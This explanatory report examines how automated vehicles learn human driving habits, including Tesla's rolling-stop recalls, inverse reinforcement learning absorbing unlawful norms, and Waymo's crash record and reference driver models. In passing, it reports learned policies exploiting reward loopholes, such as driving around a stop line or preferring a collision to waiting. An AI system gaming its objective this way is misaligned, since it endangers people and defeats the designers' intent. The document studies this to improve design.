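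The benefit was strongest when the turning car had priority. When it was unclear who should go first, the difference in clarity fell just short of significance (p = 0.057), although drivers still reported understanding the car earlier (p = 0.044). This weakens an otherwise encouraging result, because people most need a signal when priority is unclear. Clear cues also help only if the planner keeps to its decision. If it alternated between going and waiting, as the controller in the linked-simulator merges may have done, the cues would make each reversal more conspicuous. The cues come from one junction in Tianjin, so drivers elsewhere may use different ones.

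### When exaggeration misleads

If a small exaggeration makes a movement clearer, a planner that maximises legibility will keep exaggerating. Dragan and Srinivasa showed that the formula sets no limit on this in some cases, because it only compares the listed goals with one another. Suppose the car in the crossing example brakes hard to walking pace 40 metres away and creeps the rest of the way. Let the extra cost be 4 if the car is going to stop at the crossing and 8 if it is going to drive on. The formula gives a 98 per cent chance of a stop, because this movement would be even stranger for a car that was going to drive on.

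A real pedestrian can think of other explanations, such as a fault or a passenger about to get out. If a third explanation, "something else", has a constant extra cost of 3 and the same prior probability as each of the other two, the estimated chance of a stop at the crossing falls to 27 per cent. For the gentle early stop, the estimate falls only from 77 to 73 per cent.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore set a maximum for C to limit how far a legible movement may depart from the expected one. They tested seven limits on 297 people, who watched a dot move towards one of two goals. Legibility rose with the limit up to 40 and then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of the movement. Those who watched the most exaggerated version, with a limit of 320, were less confident about the goal than those who watched the version with a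 limit of 40, and more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither.

Exaggeration also fails when there are goals on both sides of the true one. Dragan and Srinivasa found that for the middle of three goals, the ordinary path was the most legible, because any exaggeration pointed to a neighbouring goal. Slowing moderately for a speed bump is similar, because it falls between driving on and stopping. If a car brakes early to make its intention clear, a pedestrian may conclude that it is yielding.

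The other objection is that early braking slows traffic. In the crossing example, it adds 2.5 seconds to the stop and delays the cars behind. But a pedestrian who recognises the signal may offset that delay by crossing sooner. Suppose she needs 3.5 seconds to cross the lane. If the car brakes late and she waits until it stops, as people in Leeds tended to do, she is clear after 11 seconds. If it brakes early and she sets off after 5 seconds, she is clear after 8.5 seconds, while the car is still moving. If she is only waiting for a bus, early braking delays the car and the traffic behind it without helping her.

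## Tesla's rolling stops and human habits that break traffic law

At American all-way stops, where every approach has a stop sign, drivers often slow to a crawl, see that nobody is coming and carry on. Other drivers expect this "rolling stop" and can easily understand it, but it is illegal. In October 2020, Tesla made some of its cars roll through stops in the same way. These cars were running a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises and remains responsible.

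Tesla later had to describe the function to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a car could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if the driver had enabled the function in the settings and the car was already below that speed. It could do this only when the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction, visibility was sufficient, and every road entering the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

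Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the function and decided on a recall the day after the second meeting. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles. A wireless software update, due to start in early February, switched the function off, so owners did not have to visit a garage. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the function. Tesla's support page, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, describes the recall as proactive and does not mention either meeting in its opening account.

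Tesla's rolling stops were human-like and predictable to other drivers, but they were also unlawful. Learning from human driving raises the same conflict. The case is not evidence of what IRL learns from people, however, because Tesla's engineers designed the rolling-stop function and wrote its conditions.

The rolling stop was probably not very dangerous when the software detected everything around the car. At 5.6 mph (2.5 metres per second), a car that brakes at 7 m/s² stops in less than half a metre once the brakes engage. But the conditions for rolling through relied on detection, and a full stop is most useful when the software has missed someone, because it gives the software and the supervising driver time to check again.

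### Red lights, wrong lanes and "Mad Max"

A year later Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles because FSD could "potentially infringe upon local traffic laws or customs". Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) lists four situations where this could happen: entering a junction late in a yellow light, driving straight on from a turn-only lane, adjusting to changing speed limits, and how long the car stayed stopped at stop signs, particularly when nobody else was there. NHTSA had asked for the recall. Tesla did not agree with the regulator's analysis but went ahead, again with a software update. It knew of no injuries.

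Traffic law and driving custom conflict at an empty stop sign. A car that waits there for three seconds obeys the law but irritates the driver behind, who expected it to roll through.

NHTSA opened a wider investigation on 7 October 2025, covering about 2.88 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) reports 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths. Most involved driving through a red light or into an opposing lane. In some, the car stopped completely at the red light and then drove into the junction. Several happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem.

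Few people habitually do these things, so imitation probably does not explain most of the incidents. Repeated failures at one junction look more like a misread signal. That December, in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla how FSD detects signals and lane markings, and whether an attentive driver could have intervened in time. The letter's definition of the alleged defect covers signals, signs and lane markings, but does not list speeding. Tesla's reply was due on 19 January 2026.

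The investigation was still open in spring 2026, when Electrek counted it as one of three concurrent federal inquiries into FSD. By then, NHTSA had upgraded a different one, into how FSD performs in poor visibility, to an engineering analysis, which is usually the last stage before a recall or a closure.

Speeding is much closer to an ordinary human habit. In October 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for information after drivers reported on social media that an aggressive FSD setting called "Mad Max" could exceed posted speed limits. The agency added that the human driver is fully responsible for obeying traffic law, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025).

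Tesla's American manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, describes five speed profiles. "Sloth", the default, stays under the limit, "Standard" matches the flow of traffic, and "Mad Max" is the fastest and changes lanes often. FSD also uses posted limits, the speed of nearby vehicles and historical data from other Teslas. If those cars' drivers usually exceeded the limit on some road, the historical data would show this, though the manual does not explain how the software uses that data.

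Earlier versions let the driver set a maximum speed. Tesla removed that control when it introduced the five profiles, although its English-language manual for the Netherlands does list a maximum-speed setting. Owners complained about the removal because they pay any speeding fines. In August 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, called maximum-speed control "an anti pattern" and wrote that the company was working on learning users' implied preferences, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s AI lead doubles down on FSD’s speed strategy*. IRL has the same aim, but his post did not name a method. Such a system could learn to speed from a driver who always speeds, as Schwager and colleagues' cruise control does.

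The latest complaint is that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records the petition, which the regulator opened for review on 9 October, and estimates the fleet at 1,000 vehicles. The evidence so far is thin, with four reported incidents, three of them from social media, and no crashes. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate. Because a robotaxi's passenger is not its driver, Tesla can't answer this complaint by saying that a human driver was responsible.

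### How an unlawful habit gets into a reward function

Suppose that at quiet all-way stops, 80 of 100 recorded drivers roll through and 20 stop, and that stopping takes two seconds longer. If delay is the only feature that differs between the two trajectories, the fitted maximum entropy model makes rolling four times as likely as stopping. Two seconds of delay must then reduce the reward by ln 4, or about 1.39, which is 0.69 per second. If a fleet's planner picks the trajectory with the highest reward, every car will roll through every time, even though a fifth of the recorded drivers stopped.

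Adding a feature for the offence and learning its weight doesn't solve the problem. Let w be the penalty for each second of delay and v the penalty for rolling through the stop. The recordings establish only that 2w − v = 1.39. If other scenes show that w is 1, then v is 0.61. These drivers give the law some weight, but v would have to exceed 2 to make stopping the better choice. Fitting the recordings more accurately won't raise v, because 0.61 accurately describes how much these drivers care about the law.

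Speeding can also reduce the weight that a learned reward function gives to the speed limit. Several of the reward functions described earlier penalise departures from the limit, for example with a term −k(u − L)², where u is the car's speed and L the limit. With this term alone, the average squared departure under the maximum entropy model is 1/(2k), and fitting adjusts k until that equals the drivers' average. If drivers keep to the limit on average, with a standard deviation of 5 km/h, the squared departure averages 25 and k is 0.02. If they average 10 km/h above it with the same spread, the squared departure averages 10² + 5² = 125 and k falls to 0.004.

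The speed limit now has a fifth of its former weight, and a modest penalty on delay is enough to make the planner exceed it. The model is also wrong about the drivers, because it predicts that they will travel 10 km/h below the limit as often as 10 km/h above it.

Short following gaps distort the learned weight on risk. A driver who stays one second behind the car in front, perhaps to stop others cutting in, accepts a lot of risk to save very little time. Unless the model has a feature for defending one's place in the lane, it can explain this behavior only by giving risk a low weight. The planner then applies that low weight in heavy rain, even if the driving was recorded on a dry morning.

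### Keeping the habit out

The most obvious remedy is to delete unlawful driving from the demonstrations or to record drivers who were told to obey the law. Deletion requires accurate position data, because noise can make a stop look like a slow roll.

Deleting the offences also changes which situations the planner learns from. Suppose 100 recorded approaches include 60 to an empty junction, where 48 drivers roll through, and 40 to a busy one, where 4 do. Deleting the offences leaves 36 stops at the busy junction but only 12 at the empty one, where rolling is most common. Those 12 drivers may also be unusual in other ways. If half of them are learner drivers who hesitate at everything, the planner will learn to hesitate.

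A hard constraint removes unlawful trajectories before the reward function scores them, much as Motional's safety filter removes dangerous ones, so it works however the recorded humans drove. This seems the best choice for a rule as clear as a stop sign, but the software has to know which rule applies. One Australian owner quoted by Teslarati says incorrect speed zones are his main reason for switching FSD off.

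The wording of the constraint also matters, because the planner still follows the learned preference as far as the constraint allows. If the rule requires only that the car's speed reach zero, a planner that penalises delay will stop for a tenth of a second. The policies trained in Tartu exploited a similar loophole by driving around the stop line. Sometimes every useful trajectory is unlawful. If a lorry breaks down beside a solid line, a car that may never cross the line will wait behind the lorry until someone tows it away.

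Engineers can instead add a penalty for breaking a rule and set its weight by hand. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* that most published driving rewards cover only basic rules, such as staying in lane and keeping to the speed limit. They favour separating these rules from safety, because the law can change with the situation.

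A penalty avoids the deadlock behind the lorry, but the planner will accept it when breaking the rule saves enough time. In the stop-sign example, where each second of delay lowers the score by 1 and rolling carries a hand-set penalty of 2.5, the car stops when rolling would save two seconds and rolls when it would save three. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a worse case, from work by Knox and colleagues, in which a stationary obstacle blocks the road. If every second of waiting lowers the score, a long enough wait lowers it more than a collision does, and the best-scoring choice is to drive into the obstacle. Raising the penalties only postpones this, and a penalty too large for any delay to outweigh brings back the deadlock.

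The remaining option is to ask people which of two trajectories they prefer and fit the reward function to their answers, usually by applying the maximum entropy rule to just those two trajectories. One advantage over using recordings of human driving is that people may approve of driving that is better than their own. The students in a study by Basu and colleagues, for example, preferred a more defensive style than their own.

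But raters are drivers too, and may mark down a three-second stop at an empty junction as timid. They can see the lost time in every clip, while a collision that a full stop would prevent might not appear in ten thousand clips. Their ratings may also depend on whether the question asks them to imagine standing on the kerb or being late for work.

### Keeping up with traffic above the limit

All of these remedies assume that the car ought to obey the law. Many drivers would disagree about motorway speeds, arguing from safety as well as convenience. Suppose the limit is 100 km/h, traffic flows at 120 km/h, and 1,000 vehicles an hour pass a given point. Each hour, about 167 vehicles will overtake a car that keeps to the limit, many after changing lanes, whereas none would need to overtake it if it matched their speed.

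The classic evidence for keeping pace with traffic is David Solomon's 1964 study of American rural highways. Crash rates were lowest for drivers near the average speed and higher for those well below or well above it. However, the slow group included cars that had slowed down to turn, which exaggerates the danger of driving steadily a little below the average.

A 1997 study in Adelaide by Kloeden and colleagues is better designed, since it compared cars that had crashed with others passing the same places. On streets with a 60 km/h limit, the risk of a crash that caused injury roughly doubled with every 5 km/h above the limit, and slower drivers showed no clear increase in risk. Because the study covered only city streets, it doesn't refute the case for matching fast traffic on motorways, but that case looks weak anywhere else.

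A slower car also needs less distance to stop. If two drivers travelling at 100 and 120 km/h see the same obstacle, react after one second and brake at 7 m/s², the first stops after 83 metres, where the second is still travelling at about 73 km/h.

The argument for matching traffic also depends on how many cars follow the policy. A single car that obeys the speed limit on a fast road creates speed differences. A large fleet of such cars would lower the average speed and reduce those differences, whereas a fleet that matches the flow helps to keep traffic fast. If that fleet is then trained on its own speeds, it could keep speeding even after the human drivers it first learned from have stopped. The argument also doesn't justify speeding in a school zone, where the danger is to children on foot rather than to the driver behind.

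### Crossing a solid line to pass a cyclist

Other unlawful norms are easier to defend. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists, 12 from universities and 6 from industry, and showed them a video of an automated vehicle taking a passenger to an important meeting. The vehicle comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty, but solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into it, and no safe passing zone is in sight.

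The experts consistently put safety first, were flexible about the rule, and also weighed efficiency, comfort and public acceptance. From their answers, Suryana and colleagues built a framework that lets a vehicle break the law within limits when strict obedience would undermine the most important values. The interviews are good evidence that specialists find an absolute ban on crossing the line unreasonable. They can't show that crossing is safe, and they account for the cyclist and the oncoming driver only through the experts' opinions.

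Suppose the car travels at 40 km/h and the cyclist at 20. Following the cyclist for a kilometre delays the passenger by 90 seconds, and the cyclist has a car behind them all the way. Drivers further back may lose patience and try to pass both. To overtake, the car has to gain about 30 metres on the cyclist, which takes 5.4 seconds and 60 metres of road. An oncoming car at the same speed covers another 60 metres in that time, so the driver or the software needs to see at least 120 metres of clear road, plus some margin. Highway engineers often paint double lines where people can't see that far, and even when the opposite lane looks empty, a car may be coming around the next bend.

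Human drivers each make this judgement for themselves, but as Suryana and colleagues point out, an automated vehicle's designers have to make it for every vehicle, so a mistake about sight distance would recur on every bend the fleet drives. That is a reason to write the exception into law. Some American states already allow drivers to cross a double line to pass a cyclist when the way is clear, and an automated vehicle's planner can follow that rule there, including its conditions.

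Tesla's rolling stop also had written conditions. It was illegal and mainly saved time, but NHTSA could discuss its operating limits with Tesla, and a single update could remove it. If a network had learned the same habit from recordings, nobody could have read the conditions from its weights. The same would be true of a car that learned to pass cyclists from drivers who cross the line. Unless its features included how far the driver could see, it would learn that people cross, but not that careful drivers wait for a straight stretch of road.

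## Waymo's robotaxis among human drivers

People in Phoenix and San Francisco encounter Waymo's robotaxis in everyday traffic, whereas a participant in a driving simulator encounters an automated vehicle only a few dozen times. Waymo's driverless fleet is the largest in the United States, and the company reports that it had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by June 2026. That is enough driving to measure how often other road users crash with the cars, but crash figures leave out encounters that only confuse or annoy people.

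Waymo has published research on learning from human driving. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a planner on about 60 days of expert driving and found that behaviour cloning alone was not good enough, even with 30 million examples. They then shifted some recorded trajectories off course to teach the planner to recover, and added penalties for collisions and leaving the road. Lu and colleagues later combined imitation with a simple hand-written reward. Neither paper infers a reward function from human drivers or describes the software that runs the fleet. The fleet's record is therefore evidence of how people fare among automated vehicles, but it does not test inverse reinforcement learning.

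### Fewer crashes of almost every kind

Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same parts of five cities. It reports 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone (about 182 against 1,023), 82 per cent fewer that set off an airbag, and 95 per cent fewer that caused a serious injury or death (3 against 58). The figures include crashes that were entirely the other driver's fault.

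| Crashes with an injury | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | −96 |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97 |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86 |
| Following an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | −59 |

The human figures come from police reports, which leave out about a third of injury crashes because drivers don't report them. Waymo chose to raise the human figure to allow for this. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent.

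The size of Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers depends heavily on the area used for comparison. Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, partly because it gives more weight to the areas where the robotaxis drive most. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used police reports from the whole urban area, including Oakland, and found a human rate of about 1.3. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco is 0.67, about half of even the lower human figure, though the two analyses count injuries somewhat differently.

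Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, so their study is a useful check on Waymo's own analysis. Since 2021, NHTSA has required operators to report crashes involving automated vehicles, including scrapes that ordinary drivers would not report to the police. The researchers read the operators' descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. The reduction ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco. There was no reduction in Austin, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

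In both analyses, empty cars make the robotaxis look safer than they otherwise would. About half of the Waymos in the IIHS sample were empty when they crashed, so fewer people were there to be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined crashes from all American operators and found that empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the difference between automated and human driving in the share of crashes that caused an injury. This doesn't affect the IIHS count of all reportable crashes, which includes those without injuries.

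The average human driver is also a modest standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo separately compares its cars with a simulated attentive driver. Neither human benchmark includes freeways, where the robotaxis had problems in November 2026.

### Does hesitant braking cause rear-end crashes?

Waymo's robotaxis had fewer front-to-rear injury crashes than expected of human drivers. These crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of those expected of human drivers, only because other kinds of crash were much further below the expected number. The larger share therefore doesn't show that other drivers run into robotaxis unusually often.

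People have suspected that automated vehicles invite rear-end crashes since the first public road tests. *Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reviewed twelve accidents, only one of which was the automated vehicle's fault. In most of the others, the driver at fault had expected the automated vehicle to behave differently. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader and colleagues, 2017) found that conventional cars rear-ended automated test cars about twice as often as they rear-ended each other. But California required test operators to report any damage, while human drivers leave many minor collisions unreported, so the reporting rules may explain some or all of the doubling.

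A better test separates crashes in which the Waymo hit the car ahead from those in which the car behind hit the Waymo. If Waymos drove like average human drivers, the IIHS study would have recorded about 22 crashes of each kind. The two human rates are equal because every rear-end crash between two cars has one striking car and one struck car. Waymos hit the car ahead twice, and other vehicles hit a Waymo from behind 13 times. The second figure is 40 per cent below the human rate, but with so few crashes the 95 per cent interval runs from 65 per cent below to 3 per cent above. The study therefore gives strong evidence that Waymos rarely hit the car ahead, and weaker evidence that other cars run into them less often than usual.

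Waymo's larger dataset also shows a reduction, with 88 front-to-rear injury crashes against an expected 169. However, this total combines both kinds of front-to-rear crash and is more sensitive than the others to the correction for unreported crashes. If that correction applies equally to every type of crash, removing it lowers the expected number to about 115 and the reduction to 23 per cent.

None of this rules out a braking problem. Suppose awkward braking caused 4 of the 13 crashes in which someone hit a Waymo from behind. The other 9 would be about 60 per cent below the human rate, so a good average would hide a real fault. The mix of roads may also hide it. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. The study had no mileage by speed limit, so it couldn't adjust for this difference.

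Jang addressed the question without using mileage data. In rear-end crashes that injured someone, deployed an airbag or required a tow truck, automated vehicles hit the car ahead about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two are equally common. The lower ratio could arise because automated vehicles rarely hit others or because they are often hit, and Jang acknowledges that abrupt braking would distort it. He argues that the data show no sign of this, because automated vehicles were no more likely than human-driven ones to be stationary when hit from behind (52 per cent of cases, against 65 per cent).

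That argument is not convincing. A car that brakes unexpectedly may still be moving when the driver behind hits it, so a lower share of stationary cars could occur alongside more crashes of this kind. The crash rates are better evidence that the ratio comes mainly from how rarely automated vehicles hit others.

Accounts of individual crashes give mixed evidence. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes fourteen real rear-end collisions from the company's earlier years. In eight of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo that had stopped or was slowing gradually for a traffic signal or traffic ahead, where any attentive driver would have expected it to slow down.

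Other cases are harder to excuse. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a filing about a Waymo that entered a junction on a yellow light, going straight, then slowed for a second, red signal beside a traffic island inside the junction. The car behind ran into it. A driver who has followed another car through on yellow probably expects it to clear the junction. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* describes a Waymo in Phoenix that braked suddenly for a cat, after which several cars ran into it and each other. Detecting the cat sooner might have allowed a gentler stop, but Waymo's report doesn't show whether it would have.

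Teoh and colleagues also judged who had contributed most to each crash. Of 53 reportable front-to-rear crashes involving any company's automated vehicles, they named the automated vehicle as the main or possible main contributor in 7, though it was the striking vehicle in only 3. In at least 4 crashes, they thought the automated vehicle might be mostly responsible even though it hit no one. That count may well be too low, because the researchers relied on descriptions written by the operators, who have little reason to mention that their car braked unnecessarily.

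Robotaxis' braking seems to contribute to some rear-end crashes, but people do not appear to hit them more often than they hit other cars. Researchers don't yet know how many crashes smoother braking would prevent. To find out, they would need to compare Waymo's braking just before these crashes with its braking at similar moments when nobody hit the car. Waymo has the sensor logs to do this, but the public reports do not include them.

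### Eleven seconds at the kerb

Most awkward encounters end without a crash. In *The Halting Problem*, Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen (2023) studied such encounters using about 18 hours of video that passengers and enthusiasts posted of rides in Waymo cars and Teslas running FSD. They examined each encounter movement by movement, as researchers analyse conversation, and focused on how road users settle who goes first.

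In one clip, two adults and two children stand at the edge of a residential street with no pedestrian crossing. A driverless car approaches and slows down, which the family could take as an offer to let them cross. The adults decline by waving the car on. A human driver would normally nod and drive past, but the car stops beside them for 11 seconds. The family reasonably takes this as a second, firmer offer and steps into the road. The car then starts to move, and they jump back onto the pavement. A passenger opens the window and apologises, explaining that it is a self-driving car.

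Each of the car's movements could make sense by itself. Slowing near people at the kerb is cautious, and so is waiting while they might step out. After 11 seconds without movement, software could reasonably predict that they will stay where they are. This explanation is a guess, because the video does not show what the software detected or predicted. But the adults' wave had no visible effect, and the car's last movement contradicted what its long stop had led them to expect.

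The family understood the car's first offer and answered it, but the encounter went wrong because the car did not respond. Slowing down early, the usual advice for making a vehicle legible, would not have helped them. The formulas for legibility describe one party moving while the other watches, but crossing a street can involve several replies.

Brown and colleagues also found the reverse problem, in which the cars failed to yield when other road users expected them to. Their videos are good evidence that these failures occur and of how they unfold, but not of how common they are, because people are more likely to post an odd ride than an uneventful one. The videos date from 2023 or earlier, and the software has changed considerably since then.

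### More assertive driving

In 2025 The San Francisco Chronicle and The Wall Street Journal reported that Waymo's cars had begun to drive more assertively, which was a deliberate change. Company managers said that the earlier cars had been so passive that they disrupted traffic, and that Waymo could not have expanded the service in a city as busy as San Francisco without the change. They wanted a "confidently assertive" car that does what other drivers expect. Such a car would also be harder to exploit than one that always gives way.

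The explanation is plausible because participants in the merging experiment by Scarì and colleagues complained about an indecisive car, and a driver can plan around a firm move more easily than a hesitant one. However, Waymo has not published a comparison of the two styles, so outsiders cannot tell whether surrounding drivers found the new one easier to predict. The crash data don't allow a comparison either, because the IIHS study ends in 2024, before the change, and Waymo's totals combine miles from before and after it.

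Observers in San Francisco noticed that Waymo's cars changed lanes more quickly and began to roll before pedestrians had fully cleared the crossing. Some welcomed this as ordinary city driving, while others thought the cars were picking up bad habits. Police saw an example in September 2025, when officers in San Bruno, south of the city, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because the car had no driver. A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send a notice of the violation to the company instead.

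Federal regulators were more concerned about school buses. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a bus that had stopped to let children off, and the school district in Austin reported many similar violations. Waymo recalled its software that December. A car at any level of assertiveness may pass a stopped school bus because its software has misread the bus's stop signals, so the violations may be unrelated to the assertive driving reported in the same months.

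### November 2026

In June 2026, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 vehicles (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). Some of its cars had driven past signs marking a ramp as closed and into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

In another such incident on 5 November (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026), three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. Separately, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard"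 warning*, quotes the department's reason as "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", which had continued despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo replied that the incidents near the construction site had caused no collisions or injuries.

Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that it had driven on them in five of its 13 operating areas. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that this was the second halt to its freeway rides in California that year. The state's restriction remains until Waymo corrects the problems, KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports.

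On 20 November, Waymo announced two recalls, which cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerns cars that enter closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that fail to stay stopped when a police officer signals by hand. An update for the hand-signal problem is already installed and a remedy for the freeway problem is still in development, according to *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, The Machine Record's summary of press coverage.

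A crash comparison would have given little warning of these problems. A robotaxi that drives through a construction zone without hitting anything adds crash-free miles to its record, even if workers had to jump out of the way. Waymo's published data include no freeway benchmark to put such driving in context, and police do not count the human drivers who stray past cones.

### Which failures involve reading people

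A driver can obey the signs, cones and barriers that mark a closed lane without guessing anyone's intentions. Engineers can treat the closure as a hard constraint, like a stop sign, provided that the software recognises it. Learning from more human driving would help only indirectly, for example by showing where other cars turn off. The repeated incursions after the June recall suggest that the many kinds of closure are difficult to recognise, or that the first remedy was too narrow.

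In the Interstate 280 encounter, by contrast, the officers were carrying out a traffic break, a practice Hogan describes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. One or more patrol cars join the freeway with their lights on and weave slowly across every lane so that nobody can pass. This opens a stretch of empty road ahead, where crews can clear debris or a wreck. Hogan had never heard of traffic breaks when he first came across one as a newcomer to California, but he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car.

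He could work it out because weaving is an inefficient way to travel, which suggested that the patrol car's driver had another goal, holding traffic back. Software can draw that conclusion only if blocking the road is among the goals it considers. If it considers only where the patrol car might be heading, it will interpret each swerve as a lane change that leaves a gap in the previous lane, and the faster trajectory goes through that gap. Waymo has not publicly explained what its car predicted, so this is one possibility among several. Failing to recognise the vehicle as a police car would have had the same result.

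Recordings of ordinary traffic would be a poor way to teach a robotaxi how to respond to a traffic break, in which a police car weaves across the lanes with its lights on to slow the traffic behind it. Traffic breaks are rare, and a reward function based on speed, gaps and comfort has no feature for a patrol car's authority. Engineers could instead write a rule against overtaking a police car that is doing this, but they would first have to know about the practice.

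Hand signals are the most direct case in which a car has to read people. An officer in a junction can hold a car at a green light or wave it through a red one, so the car has to recognise the officer, understand the gesture and let it override the traffic light. The recall's wording, that cars failed to *stay* stopped, suggests that at least some obeyed at first. A raised palm applies until the officer gives another signal, even after the officer lowers the arm and turns to face the cross traffic. A car that responds only to the gesture it can currently see would set off too early.

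Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if it loses sight of the officer directing traffic, if the person waving it through a red light is not an officer, or if the officer directs it onto a freeway where it isn't allowed to drive. Human drivers would ask through the window or follow the car in front. If the robotaxi obeyed anyone who waved, a stranger could send it through a red light with no one inside, but refusing to move without proof of authority would leave it blocking the junction the officer is trying to clear.

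## Waymo's Reference Driver as a benchmark for collision avoidance

A fleet's crash record takes millions of miles to build up, and it shows only how the cars compare with average drivers. To judge new software before releasing it, Waymo simulates dangerous situations and compares the software's response with that of a reference driver model, a simulated competent human driver. Most of the human models described so far help a planner choose its own movements or predict other people's, but a reference driver model is used only to estimate how well a person would have avoided the crash.

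### A driver who never looks away

Waymo's earlier model is NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. This imaginary driver is sober and already looking at the hazard when it appears. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that nobody drives like this all the time, but argue that people can reasonably expect a driver to be attentive and sober.

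NIEON predicts when such a driver would react. A fixed reaction time would not work well because a hazard often has no clear beginning. For example, a car on a side road may be visible for several seconds before a driver can tell that it won't give way. Analysts therefore mark when the car's movement first departs from what a driver would expect and when the danger becomes unmistakable. The longer the gap between these moments, the later the model reacts. Waymo's researchers estimated this relationship from recordings of real crashes and near misses.

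The model then brakes, reaching a deceleration of 8.3 m/s² in just under 0.3 seconds. The program also simulates braking while swerving left and while swerving right, and counts the best of the three outcomes. This makes NIEON harder to beat, because a human driver has to pick one maneuver without knowing the outcome.

Waymo requires its software to match or outperform NIEON within each group of similar situations, though not in every individual situation. Waymo (2022) reports that the company used this test, among others, before it removed the safety drivers from its cars in Chandler, downtown Phoenix and San Francisco. It also reports that the company has applied the test to new software since then.

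### The Reference Driver, step by step

NIEON needs people to annotate each situation, and it selects one manoeuvre without adjusting it. In June 2026, Waymo introduced the Reference Driver (ReD), which runs automatically and simulates the driver's whole response (Waymo, 2026). Waymo developed it with Delft University of Technology. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström et al., 2026), published in Nature Communications, describes the model.

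Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which people act so that they observe what they expect and prefer. A driver prefers to see her car in its lane, moving at the speed she wants, with nothing about to hit it. If an oncoming car crosses the centre line, the future she now expects is far from the one she prefers, so she looks for a plan that would make the two match again.

The model turns this into a calculation that it repeats every 0.2 seconds, starting with what a person could see. The simulated driver sees the angle the other car takes up in the field of view and the rate at which that angle grows, but can't measure the car's speed directly. The driver can't detect growth slower than 0.00215 radians per second. The rate is roughly the car's width times the closing speed, divided by the square of the distance. For a car 1.72 metres wide, a driver closing in at 2 metres per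 second can't detect the growth until the gap is down to about 40 metres.

Next, the program represents the driver's beliefs about the other car as 75 possible futures, each with random variations in steering and acceleration. It favours futures in which the other car stays in its lane and yields when it should. If every physically possible future counted equally, the simulated driver would take evasive action whenever a car was in the next lane. Once the other car breaks a rule, the program stops favouring futures in which it behaves well, so dangerous futures make up more of the sample.

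The driver's current plan now looks worse than it did. The program calculates how far the plan's expected score falls below the best possible score, and calls this shortfall surprise. It adds up the surprise over time:

new total = old total + λ · surprise

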